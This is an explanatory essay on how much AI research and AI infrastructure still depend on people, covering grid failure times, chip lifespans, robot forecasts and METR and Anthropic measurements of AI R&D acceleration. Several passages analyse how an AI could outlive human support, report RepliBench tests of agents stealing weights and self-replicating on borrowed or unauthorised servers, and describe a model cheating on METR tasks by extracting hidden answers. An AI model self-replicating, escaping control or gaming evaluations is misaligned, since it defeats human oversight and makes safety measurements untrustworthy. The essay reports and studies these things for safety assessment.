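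But people learn research taste without millions of examples. A researcher may complete only a few dozen projects in a career. They learn much of their taste from supervisors, reviews, and arguments about other people's work, and a lot of this is in writing that models can read. This shows that slow feedback cannot be a complete obstacle, though it does not prove that models can learn taste from that writing.

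Laboratories could also create faster feedback for smaller decisions. Anthropic's next-step test already has most of what a training method needs. A laboratory could hide the end of thousands of old sessions, ask a model what to do next, and reward the suggestions preferred by a judge that is given the ending. When a suggestion takes only an hour to try, the laboratory could test it directly, but for a decision about which architecture to develop over two years, it would have to rely on the judge's opinion.

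It is uncertain whether AI judges are good enough for this. The rejections in the shadow evaluations suggest that models may be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it. If so, a laboratory could use their judgements to train them to do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also gave serious and trivial faults similar weight, and in Epoch AI's November test the models preferred their own output to better human work. Training on such judgements could make both problems worse.

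The first reading seems more likely for choices that play out within days or weeks. Models are improving at these, and laboratories can check the results. There is much less evidence about choices that take years to play out, and progress on the shorter-term choices may not carry over to them.

AI research might not need much taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A laboratory with cheap agents can also try many ideas instead of predicting which will work, but the cost of experiments limits how many. If it has 1,000 ideas and enough chips to test 100, it still has to choose, and Anthropic already reports far more ideas than it can pursue. Taste therefore matters most for the largest training runs, which a company can afford only a few times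 a year.

### How few people it takes

If AI never learns to choose goals well, people would still limit the speed of research, but very few of them would be needed to choose those goals. One researcher can set a goal for thousands of agents, so a laboratory could depend on human direction and still do without nearly all of its staff, leaving most people with no leverage.

AI's need for human direction does not protect against a person who wants to do harm, because that person has already chosen the goal. An AI with its own aims would not need anyone to choose its goals, but it would still have to notice when a plan was failing and think of a better one, which is what the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

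## Electricity, chips, machines and maintenance

A laboratory that had replaced all its researchers with AI agents would still need miners, power-plant crews and chip technicians. The argument that AI would not destroy people it needs relies mainly on this physical dependence. The argument is stronger if AI would fail quickly without these workers and if machines could not replace them soon.

### From quartz mine to data centre

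The AI production stack runs from mines to data centres. Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence outlines it in a few steps, from quartz through wafers and chips to buildings and power. With the steps in between, it looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Dig, crush and wash quartz, copper ore and other minerals | Operate and repair the diggers, plan blasting |
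| Silicon and wafers | Purify and melt silicon, grow crystals, slice them into discs | Maintain furnaces, replace worn crucibles |
| Chip-making equipment | Cut and measure parts | Assemble, install and service the equipment |
| Chip factories | Print and etch patterns, carry wafers around | Repair machines, trace defects, adjust settings |
| Servers | Place chips on boards, run tests | Assemble racks, connect cables and pipes |
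| Electricity | Generate power, make small adjustments to supply | Deliver fuel, run control rooms, repair lines |
| Data centres | Run and monitor the servers | Construct buildings, replace parts, maintain cooling |

Every stage also needs drivers to move its products, and farmers and water engineers to keep the other workers alive.

Some stages of chipmaking have very few suppliers. Factories melt silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, its mines stopped for about two weeks. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it keeps engineers at its customers' factories to service the machines.

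Chip factories have automated most of their routine work. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and hardly anyone touches it. Software routes it from machine to machine on vehicles that run along ceiling rails. People remain mostly to repair machines and deal with defective batches. Korean newspapers reported in early 2024 that Samsung wanted chip factories without human workers by 2030, which would require machines to do the repairs too.

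AI has begun to take over diagnosing faults in data centres. *HardwareDx* (2026) reports an average of 15–18 minutes between failures, or 80 to 96 failures a day, in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Engineers used to write rules by hand for finding the broken part, and needed new rules for each new type of machine. *HardwareDx* describes a model that instead learns from the physical layout of the hardware. The model cut the engineering time needed to define about 400 symptoms for a new type of machine from two months to one.

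If the fault is a broken part, a person or a robot still has to replace it. Researchers at Microsoft have built a pair of robot arms for one such job. One arm moves the tangled cables out of the way, and the other plugs a transceiver, a small part that sends data down a cable, into the cleared port. The arms have done this in a laboratory, while a technician does it many times a day along with dozens of other jobs.

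### The first day without people

If all human work stopped at once and no machine took it over, electricity would fail first. Una, an engineer who had spent many months in control rooms, estimated how long North American power plants would run unattended. *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* was her answer to a reader's question for the column The Straight Dope.

Coal plants would shut down first. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor that fills the plant's bunkers, and without them a plant may start losing power in two to four hours. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expected many coal plants to shut themselves down within 12–18 hours. Gas plants could last until the pipelines lost pressure, after one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and dams for days or weeks.

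Most of these plants would shut down sooner, because a grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. As plants dropped out, automatic protection would disconnect others. Una guessed that there would be scattered blackouts within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would have no power within 24. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of events shut down more than 265 plants within a few hours, even though operators worked hard to contain it.

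Una wrote when coal supplied 51% of American electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth, and gas has made up much of the difference, so the first failures might come somewhat later. But gas plants keep little or no fuel on site. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicted that plants would shut down within a day, though the article was promoting small independent grids, which is a reason to stress the weakness of the large one.

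Data centres have batteries that last for minutes, after which diesel generators take over. According to National Geographic, most generators at places like hospitals would last at most two days without people to refuel and maintain them, and 40% fail. Data centres tend to maintain their generators better, but they would still run out of fuel within days. If the cooling failed earlier, the chips would shut down automatically within minutes to avoid overheating.

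An AI that had no robots but could use the control rooms would do better. Control room operators are scarce, highly skilled and, according to *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), hard to replace. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that a power company could run out of them within weeks if one infection sent a whole shift into quarantine. But operators mainly read screens and make decisions, so AI may be able to replace them before it can replace the bulldozer drivers.

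Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators had time to prepare. This scenario gives some idea of what such an AI could achieve. The AI could cut off most customers and divide the grid into islands. Coal plants had 45–60 days of fuel on hand, which they could stretch to six months at low output. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more. Mulhall and colleagues say these plants need refuelling every 18–24 months, which takes hundreds of specialists. Dams could keep running until an essential part wore out.

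| What stops | Nobody in control | AI in the control rooms, but no robots | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | 12–18 hours | 45 days to 6 months | Una |
| Most of the grid | about 24 hours | weeks or months, in islands | Una; the islands' life is inferred from fuel stocks |
| Backup generators | 1–2 days | much the same, without fuel deliveries | National Geographic |
| Nuclear plants | days to a week | a year or more | Una; Mulhall and colleagues |
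| Dams | days or weeks | until an essential part fails | Una |

### How long chips last

Chips would outlast the grid by years. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, estimated that GPUs last about five to seven years. Newer figures suggest that this is too short for the chips themselves, although companies often replace them sooner.

Cloud companies retired Nvidia's K80 at about seven years old, the V100 at about eight and the P100 at about nine, although all of them still worked (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). On Delta, an American research system, technicians replaced only 0.36% of A100 cards and 0.82% of the newer H100 cards per year. If the higher rate stayed constant, more than nine in ten cards would still work after ten years. However, the rate would probably rise with age, and both figures are based on only six replaced cards in total.

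Buyers also expect old chips to keep working. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that the data-centre company CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a model from 2020, until 2029. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in a French supercomputer run heavy workloads for five or six years and then lighter ones for several more. It assumes that the cooling system lasts 20 years and the power equipment 25.

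Shorter figures for the lifespan of AI chips usually don't measure time to failure. The investor Michael Burry's figure of two to three years is how long he thinks the chips earn enough to justify their price. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) explains that data centres plan to replace many GPUs about every three years to make room for newer ones. The paper describes running a language model with 70 billion parameters on discarded V100s, which by then sold for as little as $60.

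The equipment around the chips breaks far more often than the chips themselves. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' attached memory caused 22.9% of them, devices such as drives and network cards caused another 18%, and the part of the GPU that does the calculations caused 7.4%. Restarting a server fixes many of these problems, but not all. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and these failures often require repair by the manufacturer.

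*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which studied failures on Delta, projects that larger systems would need 5–20% more hardware than they use at any moment to cover for equipment that is out of service. Few GPU cards need replacing, but keeping them available takes constant work.

An AI could keep running if the grid failed and it had its own solar panels. A thousand servers with eight GPUs each need about 12 megawatts, including cooling. Since panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their maximum output, a 50-megawatt solar farm with plenty of batteries could power the servers. But if 2% of the servers failed each month and nobody repaired them, about 300 would be left after five years. At 5% a month, about 50 would be left.

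Robots able to swap parts between broken servers could greatly slow this decline. The AI would then have many years to learn to make chips, rather than the few days the grid would last. Heninger's warning is therefore right about nearly all of today's AI, which would stop within days, but less certain for a small group of copies that had prepared their own power supply and robots.

### How many people AI needs

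Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is a guess, and nobody has counted them. The closest estimate was made for a different purpose. Mulhall and colleagues estimated that 27 million Americans, with a 90% range of 14 to 48 million, would have to keep working in person during an extreme pandemic for society to continue functioning.

Many of those workers, such as nurses, do little for AI directly, and the estimate leaves out the Taiwanese engineers who make AI chips. Still, the low end of the range shows how much the total grows when it includes people who support other workers. It includes 660,000 workers in energy and 1.6 million in telecommunications, but 5.7 million in food and agriculture, who supply the others with food.

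The total also depends on how one divides workers between AI and everything else. Data centres use around 5% of American electricity, and 5% of the 660,000 energy workers would be 33,000 people. But a power company can't run 5% of a grid with 5% of its staff. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites estimates that a refinery would have to close if it lost 30% of its workers, and that about 90% of the staff at a water-treatment plant are critical. If AI needs most of the grid's workers to get any power at all, the right number is closer to 660,000, twenty times as many.

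Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. By that test, AI still needs a plant's workers as a group, even if the plant could run without any one of them.

### Ten years or fifty

In a debate published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Lee mainly discuss how quickly machines could replace these people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and adds in Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives within twenty and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

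They disagree partly about whether robots lack good bodies or good brains. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, while robots still find it hard to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier, because it is mostly physics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Other sensors might compensate for this, just as lidar helps self-driving cars whose cameras see less well than eyes.

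Cotra thinks robots' brains are a larger problem than their bodies. If a robot can do a job when a person controls it remotely, its body is good enough for that job. In 2024, Stanford researchers showed that a person could cook a meal by controlling a two-armed robot on wheels that had simple grippers for hands and cost about $32,000. This supports Cotra's view for kitchen work, though repairing a cable in a crawl space requires a more capable body. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs.

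### Building enough robots

Factories are making many more humanoid robots than a year ago, but estimates of the number differ. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of 2026. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 for the same period. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's global count of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, which also implies about 22,000 in the first half.

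The lower figure is probably safer, since 廖 notes that the industry body did not disclose how it counted. Even that figure exceeds the roughly 17,000 robots that an earlier report implies for all of 2025. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 robots to 50,000.

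In the debate, Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots had good enough bodies and production doubled every year. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, annual production would reach 51 million in 2036, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes each year. The total made would be 102 million, just above the bottom of the range of 100 million to a billion that Lee expects the world to need. Lee would allow 10 to 20 years for such an expansion, starting from a prototype with all the abilities of a person, which he thinks nobody is close to building.

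Sales figures don't show that today's robots are useful enough to start the count. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. UBTECH, one of the largest Chinese makers, has robots handling, sorting and inspecting parts on trial production lines. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or roughly $100,000 each including services. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that manufacturers have shown they can build robots at scale, but not that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify doing so.

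Lee puts most weight on maintenance. He describes a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so the owner has to send it back to the factory. A fleet of 100 million such robots would need 5.2 billion repairs a year. If each robot ran for a year between failures, the fleet would need only 100 million repairs. A human body, by contrast, can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

His other example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When Lee saw them six years ago, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits all contributed. The example is good evidence that a working robot can take years to spread. It is weaker evidence about chip factories and power plants, where downtime costs far more than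 a late delivery and owners will pay more to avoid it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Money might not be enough if the robots lack the necessary know-how. Lee guesses that the world would need decades to restart chip factories without their employees, because the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never write down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault.

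Two cases support him up to a point. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's chip factory in Texas, and the factory's experienced staff needed about six weeks to restore normal production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers there to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and the factory was producing chips in quantity by early 2025. Newcomers can therefore learn the work within a few years, but those in Arizona had experts to teach them.

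Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first. Lee doubts that the training would be profitable, since the people who have this knowledge may not be what limits a factory's output. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that people often cite a shortage of trained workers as an obstacle to building chip factories in America. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the shortage may be of expertise rather than of workers.

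In Lee's thought experiment the experts vanish overnight, while in Cotra's forecast they spend ten years working beside machines that record what they do. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for an AI that attacks early, but much less of one for an AI that people have been training to run chip factories.

Collier also asked about the thousands of minor components whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make these, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time. If that prediction is wrong, people would still be making valves and seals for AI long after robots had taken over the chip factories.

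### The last 1% and a workforce of thousands

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. Industry has strongly favoured such machines so far. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, around a hundred times the number of humanoids that factories will ship this year.

In Cotra's version of an AI-directed workforce, only thousands of people would be needed to do the work that millions of robots could not. Lee objects that this work is too scattered for so few people. For example, if AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there.

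If machines took over 99% of the work of 30 million people, the remaining 1% would be equivalent to 300,000 full-time jobs. Spread evenly over three million mines, substations and other sites, that work would require a person at each site for about 48 minutes a day. Having one person live at each site would take three million people, most of whom would have little to do. One technician could cover ten sites if they were close together, but would have little time to travel between them. To manage with 3,000 people, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work, and the people would have to be able to reach all the remaining work.

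An AI population could also rely on fewer sites, because it wouldn't need most of the products today's economy makes and could concentrate on a few mines, one grid and older types of chip. This makes Cotra's estimate of thousands of people more plausible for a small AI population than for one the size of today's. She considers the number important because, if AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to find enough who were willing or could be forced to help.

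### Routes that avoid robots

Much of Lee's case would no longer apply if AI did not need today's kind of machinery. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory research towards small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

Lee answers that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers still can't build something as efficient as a bird that can land on a branch. Human hands may have similar advantages that steel and plastic never match, which is partly why he thinks self-sufficient AI might never arrive. He accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it could take decades. Neither side has much evidence, since they disagree about how fast systems far more intelligent than any person could invent things.

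A less radical option is to make chips in a simpler way. The chip industry chose its current methods because they are cheap at very large volumes. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines and are much easier to build, but they are far too slow for a company that has to make a profit. An AI population with plenty of time and robots could build thousands of them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and clean rooms, so the supply chain would be shorter but would not disappear.

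### Borrowed computers

An AI could run for a while without owning chips, machines or a power supply, by renting servers or using other people's without permission. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks test whether an agent can obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, start a copy on another machine and keep the copy running.

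Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 when only the hardest tasks were counted. The models did worst at passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, again in simplified conditions. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so agents can probably do more now than these results show.

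Copies of an AI running on rented servers also need an income. When Cotra wrote in January 2026, the leading models still could not run a vending machine at a profit. But this is a weak barrier, because stolen money or a human accomplice could cover the rent.

An AI copied onto someone else's computer would no longer need its developer, but it would still need the same technicians and power-plant crews as any other customer's program. Those workers could keep it running for years without knowing it was there.

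## How the decline in human involvement has been measured

Several groups now track how much AI research still depends on people. They test what models can do by themselves, ask workers how much AI helps them, estimate who leads the work inside a company, or inspect a company's records as outsiders. Nobody has counted the people who keep AI's power plants and chip factories running.

Cotra's removal test, which gauges dependence on people by how far output would fall without them, is a useful standard for judging these methods. A method can show how much AI research depends on people only if it provides some evidence of what machines would produce alone.

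### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, comes closest to measuring machines alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

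chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

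*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, which covers only the period since 2023.

The test works only while models still fail some of the tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half is beyond the longest tasks, and there is little data to estimate it from. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until the autumn. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI gives a range of 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview, two months later, reached "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the best models of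 early December would have a horizon of nearly 60 hours. To test that properly, METR would need tasks that take an expert a week or more, and would have to pay several experts to do each one.

The results are also easy to shift because they rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one range important for earlier models contained only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more raised the horizon considerably. Many were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which laboratories train their models on for commercial reasons. The horizon may therefore grow faster than ability at other work, even if no laboratory is trying to improve its score.

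The pseudonymous blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another weakness, which is that METR treats the human times as exact. Including the people who tried and failed raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

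Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted runs with cheating as successes.

In November, METR published a revised version in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests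 of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

A time horizon is therefore good evidence of what machines can do alone once a person has described the task and decided what counts as success. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it compares a model with a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. A laboratory that lost its staff would also lose everyone who writes the task descriptions.

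### What workers report

Surveys and trials cover ordinary work, including the messy parts, but they measure what AI adds to people's output. METR ran a trial in early 2025 that its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) called promising as an early warning of automated AI research. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

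METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a repeat of the trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. AI would probably have helped most with these tasks, so METR thought the true gains were larger than the trial showed. As people rely on AI more, it becomes harder to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison.

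Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics, about how AI had changed their work, a method that doesn't need a comparison group. METR asked about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may never have been worth a week's work.

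The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 across three versions of the question. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. On a version that covered several years, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

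These figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

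Even perfectly accurate survey answers would not show how much AI depends on people. The survey had no question about what the AI would produce if the person left, and respondents would have had no good way of knowing.

### Anthropic's estimate of who leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the agents. Anthropic tried to measure the first directly by using its own models to rate who was leading the work. By this index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for Engadget in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

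Leading a piece of work means more than helping with it, so the index is more informative than the share of code that Claude writes or the number of hours that agents run. But any such percentage depends on how the company weights different kinds of work. For example, in a month with 90 one-hour jobs and 10 90-hour jobs, if Claude led 80 of the small jobs and one of the large ones, it would lead 81% of the jobs but only 17% of the hours. Weighting by importance could give an even lower figure if people keep the decisions that matter most.

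Using Claude as the rater lets Anthropic classify far more work than people could read, but it risks favouritism, which researchers have found in models that judge their own output. A rater that works from written records could also miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation and credit it to the agent that later carried it out. If the same rater assessed both months, a constant bias would distort the change between them less than it would distort each month's figure. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as lenient rating, but the 26% figure is much less certain than the rise itself.

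In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that, if the index continues on its path, Claude would lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The projection relies on a few months of data, and the work Claude took over first may have been the easiest to hand over.

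An AI that leads projects under supervision can also be strictly dependent on people. If Claude led every project but each one would stop permanently without an occasional human correction, the index could be 100% even though Claude would produce nothing without people.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of tests it had run after the model's release, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of fewer than 20 of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall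 risk because of its size, its wording and what the 2025 trial had shown about such estimates.

METR also made the more basic criticism that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate it long before then.

In October, METR published a review of a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Its best guess was again that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training meant to give them good aims. Measuring capability is therefore much more important, since the main reason for thinking the risk is low will hold only while the models' capabilities remain limited. The best-known capability test has trouble measuring the newest models.

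### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the evaluators neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

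Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
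| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a story of steady progress with one sudden jump at Mythos, but that this story is hard to maintain once unreleased models are added.

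METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Removing AI would then slow progress by 40%, slightly less than the 47% implied if AI caused the whole 1.9-fold increase.

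Progress was already fast at the starting point of the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Compared with the years before April 2024, today's pace would look considerably more than twice as fast, but much of the difference would come from new training methods rather than work done by AI.

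METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR said that even the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that a team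 member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

The assessment did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

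### How much faster the researchers must be

The doubled pace is the rate at which the models are improving. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that people must be working much more than twice as fast to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

She reasons that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and that AI is speeding up only the algorithms. If each originally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without extra growth in compute requires three units from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute contributes only half as much as algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.

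Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a Cobb-Douglas model like Kwa's implies that labour has to increase 4 to 9 times, the square of the desired speed-up. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the figure might be about 10 after several months of acceleration. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

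Other estimates of how much researchers' productivity must rise to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to be about five times as fast. It quotes Anthropic's estimate that the productivity gain would need to be about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. With estimates ranging from 5 to 40, the same staff survey can support very different conclusions about overall progress. METR avoids this problem by measuring the models' improvement directly, but it then has to work out how much of that improvement AI caused.

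### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

AI companies use measurements like these to decide when their own safety rules apply. Cotra describes a threshold with two conditions in the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra computing power. Anthropic told investors in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

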